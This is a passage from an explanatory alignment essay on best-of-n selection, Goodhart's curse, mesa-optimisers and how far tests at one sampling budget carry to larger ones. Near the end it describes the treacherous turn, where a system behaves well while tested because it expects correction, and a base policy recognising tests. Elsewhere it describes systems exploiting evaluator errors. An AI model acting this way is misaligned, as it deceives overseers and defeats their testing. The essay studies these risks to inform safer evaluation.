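For most safety purposes the wider boundary is more useful, because only the selected outputs affect anybody. Testing the base policy alone would show one flawed answer in a thousand but would not reveal that the evaluator scores flawed answers higher. The narrower boundary helps identify what to fix. In the three-answer example the evaluator is at fault, so retraining it would help more than making the base policy produce slightly fewer flawed answers.

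### The dispute over building systems around an evaluator

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about whether a very capable system should search for high evaluations at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term Goodhart's curse for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, a powerful search for high values of a proxy tends to find the places where the proxy is too high.

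The page gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are right on average, but if the errors are independent and normally distributed, picking the highest estimate selects a losing action about 90% of the time. The figure is 38% with one action of each kind and practically 100% with fifty of each. The search selects losing actions without being aimed at them, because most of the high estimates belong to the actions whose estimates are most uncertain.

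*Edge instantiation* is the idea that maximising one feature of a solution often pushes the others to extremes, which suggests what the highest-scoring outputs might look like. A system that maximises the number of smiling faces will make each face as small as possible, and the result will look nothing like the happy people its designers had in mind. Forbidding one extreme solution tends to produce another just beyond the new limit. Stahlberg and Byrne saw a mild version of this when a minimum length replaced empty translations with ones that were still far too short.

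Capping the score may not prevent extreme behaviour either. Suppose a system gets 1 point if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. It can still raise its expected score by taking extreme measures to increase the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. This is a reason to limit the search itself, as quantilizers do, although *Edge instantiation* warns that a single maximising step elsewhere in the system could bring the problem back.

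A system could also treat its score as an uncertain estimate and avoid outputs it is unsure about. The penalty for unfamiliar answers that Yu, Wu and Block tested works roughly like this. *Goodhart's Curse* predicts that a strong enough search would then find outputs that the system is confidently wrong about. Yu, Wu and Block used at most 512 samples in their experiments, far from the kind of search Yudkowsky has in mind.

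These arguments are about very powerful optimisers, and they do not establish when the harm begins. *Goodhart's Curse* says that the exact conditions "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and it makes an exception for positively correlated normal distributions. Researchers have since worked out several of the missing conditions for best-of-n.

An agent that knows only that its proxy is imperfect has no reason to optimise it less. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that thinks each possible error in its proxy is exactly as likely as the opposite error. The errors cancel on average, so the agent still does best by maximising the proxy. To do better, it needs to know something about where the errors are. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines when maximising a proxy does harm and suggests that such cases are a problem for applying decision theory, which normally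 recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the bolder claim that strong optimisation plausibly leads by default to a point where the developer's utility falls as the proxy rises. Gui and colleagues found only a few declines at modest budgets, too few to call this the default for best-of-n with current evaluators.

Some alignment researchers think the mistake is giving a system the goal of being evaluated highly, rather than having it use evaluations as a tool. A student who wants to understand chemistry may use test marks to decide what to revise, so a marking error that hides a gap in her knowledge is bad for her. A student who only wants high marks would be glad of the error and might look for more. If that student were far cleverer than the examiner, she could find errors to exploit in any marking scheme.

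A system that cared about the subject itself would try to avoid fooling its own judgement, because being fooled would not advance its goal. On this argument, its values could be somewhat inaccurate without causing disaster, since no part of the system would be searching for cases where they fail.

Critics reply that this moves the difficulty to training. Developers would have to give the system the right values, and they could easily instil slightly different ones, such as a concern for sounding like a good chemist. The system would then pursue the wrong thing just as capably. A sensible agent may consider only a few plans, but that doesn't help by itself, because something must have selected those plans. Critics add that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular system can't exploit its errors.

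Defenders of the argument reply that being slightly wrong about what is valuable is much less dangerous than having an adversary search for your mistakes. Neither side has tested this on systems capable enough for it to matter, and whether the defenders are right probably depends on how large the errors in the instilled values are.

Best-of-n falls between the two students. The selection rule uses only the score, which makes it like the student who only wants marks. But the base policy that writes the candidates isn't optimizing for the score, and with few samples its usual outputs still determine most of what the system can return. Reinforcement learning against the same evaluator could remove this protection by training the base policy to write whatever scores well.

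### Search that develops inside a model

Everything so far assumes that people wrote the search program and can inspect it. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned that training might produce a search inside the model, with an objective that nobody chose. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser.

They offer a simple model of when this would happen. Training has a total of P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. It can use them to tune the model's responses directly, or to build a search that supplies x bits of its own on every task. Building that search costs f(x) bits. If there are N different tasks, and each needs its own solution, the optimisation available for each task is

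(P − f(x))/N + x.

Direct tuning has to be divided among all the tasks, but an internal search works at full strength on each one. Suppose each bit of internal search takes c bits to build. Adding search then helps whenever there are more than c tasks. The more varied the tasks, the more training should favour models that search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and they wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

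They also suggested that programming a search explicitly, as in AlphaZero, might reduce the pressure for training to create one. Developers could then train the evaluator directly to predict the intended reward. This makes the objective easier to find and examine, but the objective may still be wrong, because the training data doesn't determine how the evaluator should score outputs unlike any in that data.

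An internal search would weaken the best argument for the fixed-ranking view. Anyone reading a best-of-n program can see the scoring function and confirm that it stays the same. If a model searches within its own computations, or perhaps in a long chain of reasoning, a reader would have to find the objective among billions of weights, and there may not be a single objective. Even with fixed weights, the model may judge candidates differently after ten pages of reasoning than after one, because the earlier text can affect its judgement. Observers would mostly have to rely on behaviour, where Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies in full.

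### What a test at one budget can establish

Many developers hope to test a system while it is weak and then trust it when it is stronger. *Context disaster*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of alignment, explains why this can fail. The option that best meets a goal may be harmless when the system has few options to choose from, but harmful when it has more. The entry compares testing to drawing from a barrel, which supports statistical conclusions about that barrel but weaker ones about another. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* notes that the same failure can affect criteria learned in training, which would include learned evaluators.

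For best-of-n, however, the two barrels are closely related. Suppose developers test the system with n samples and then use it with a larger number N. Dividing the formula for one budget by the formula for the other gives

π_N(y) / π_n(y) = (N/n) · F(y)^(N−n) ≤ N/n.

Taking ten times as many samples can therefore make any kind of failure at most ten times as common, whatever the evaluator gets wrong.

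If testers examine 1,000 answers at n = 16 and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate at that budget is below 0.3%. The table shows the most they can conclude about larger budgets.

| Samples in use | Highest failure rate consistent with the test |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 19% |
| More than 5,300 | No limit |

The guarantee still holds only if the test questions and the base policy's behaviour match those in actual use. Arbital describes a separate danger, the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well during testing because it expects its developers to change it if it doesn't. An ordinary evaluator doesn't plan this way, but a capable base policy might recognise a test and write different candidates than it would in actual use.

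Testing only at the largest budget isn't enough either. In the three-answer example, a test with 1,000 samples would find no ordinary answers, although they make up 90% of what the system returns without search. A low-ranked output can be common at small budgets and almost disappear at large ones, so a large-budget test combined with the formula gives no useful limit on how often that output appears at small budgets.

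Someone who takes the fixed-ranking view can learn more by studying the ranking itself than by testing the system at one setting. Testers can draw 10,000 outputs for each of a few questions, sort them by proxy score and have people read samples from every part of the list, including the top. In the three-answer example, the top answer in such a pool is almost certain to be flawed, so reading only that answer for each question would reveal the problem. Reading 1,000 unselected answers would miss it 37% of the time. Once the testers know how quality varies with rank, they can estimate the true score at every budget up to the size of the pool. If the task has an exact check, such as the result of a finished game, they can do this without human readers.

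On the behavioural view, a system with a different search budget is for practical purposes a different system. Passing a test at 38 samples shows only that the system is safe at 38 samples, so a developer who wants to use 1,000 has to test again, as they would for a new model. This requires more testing, and for best-of-n it ignores useful information about how the budgets are related. But it is the more cautious rule for long chains of reasoning and for search inside a model, where no known formula connects one budget to the next and testers have no ranking to inspect. An approval for such a model would have to state the largest reasoning budget it covers.
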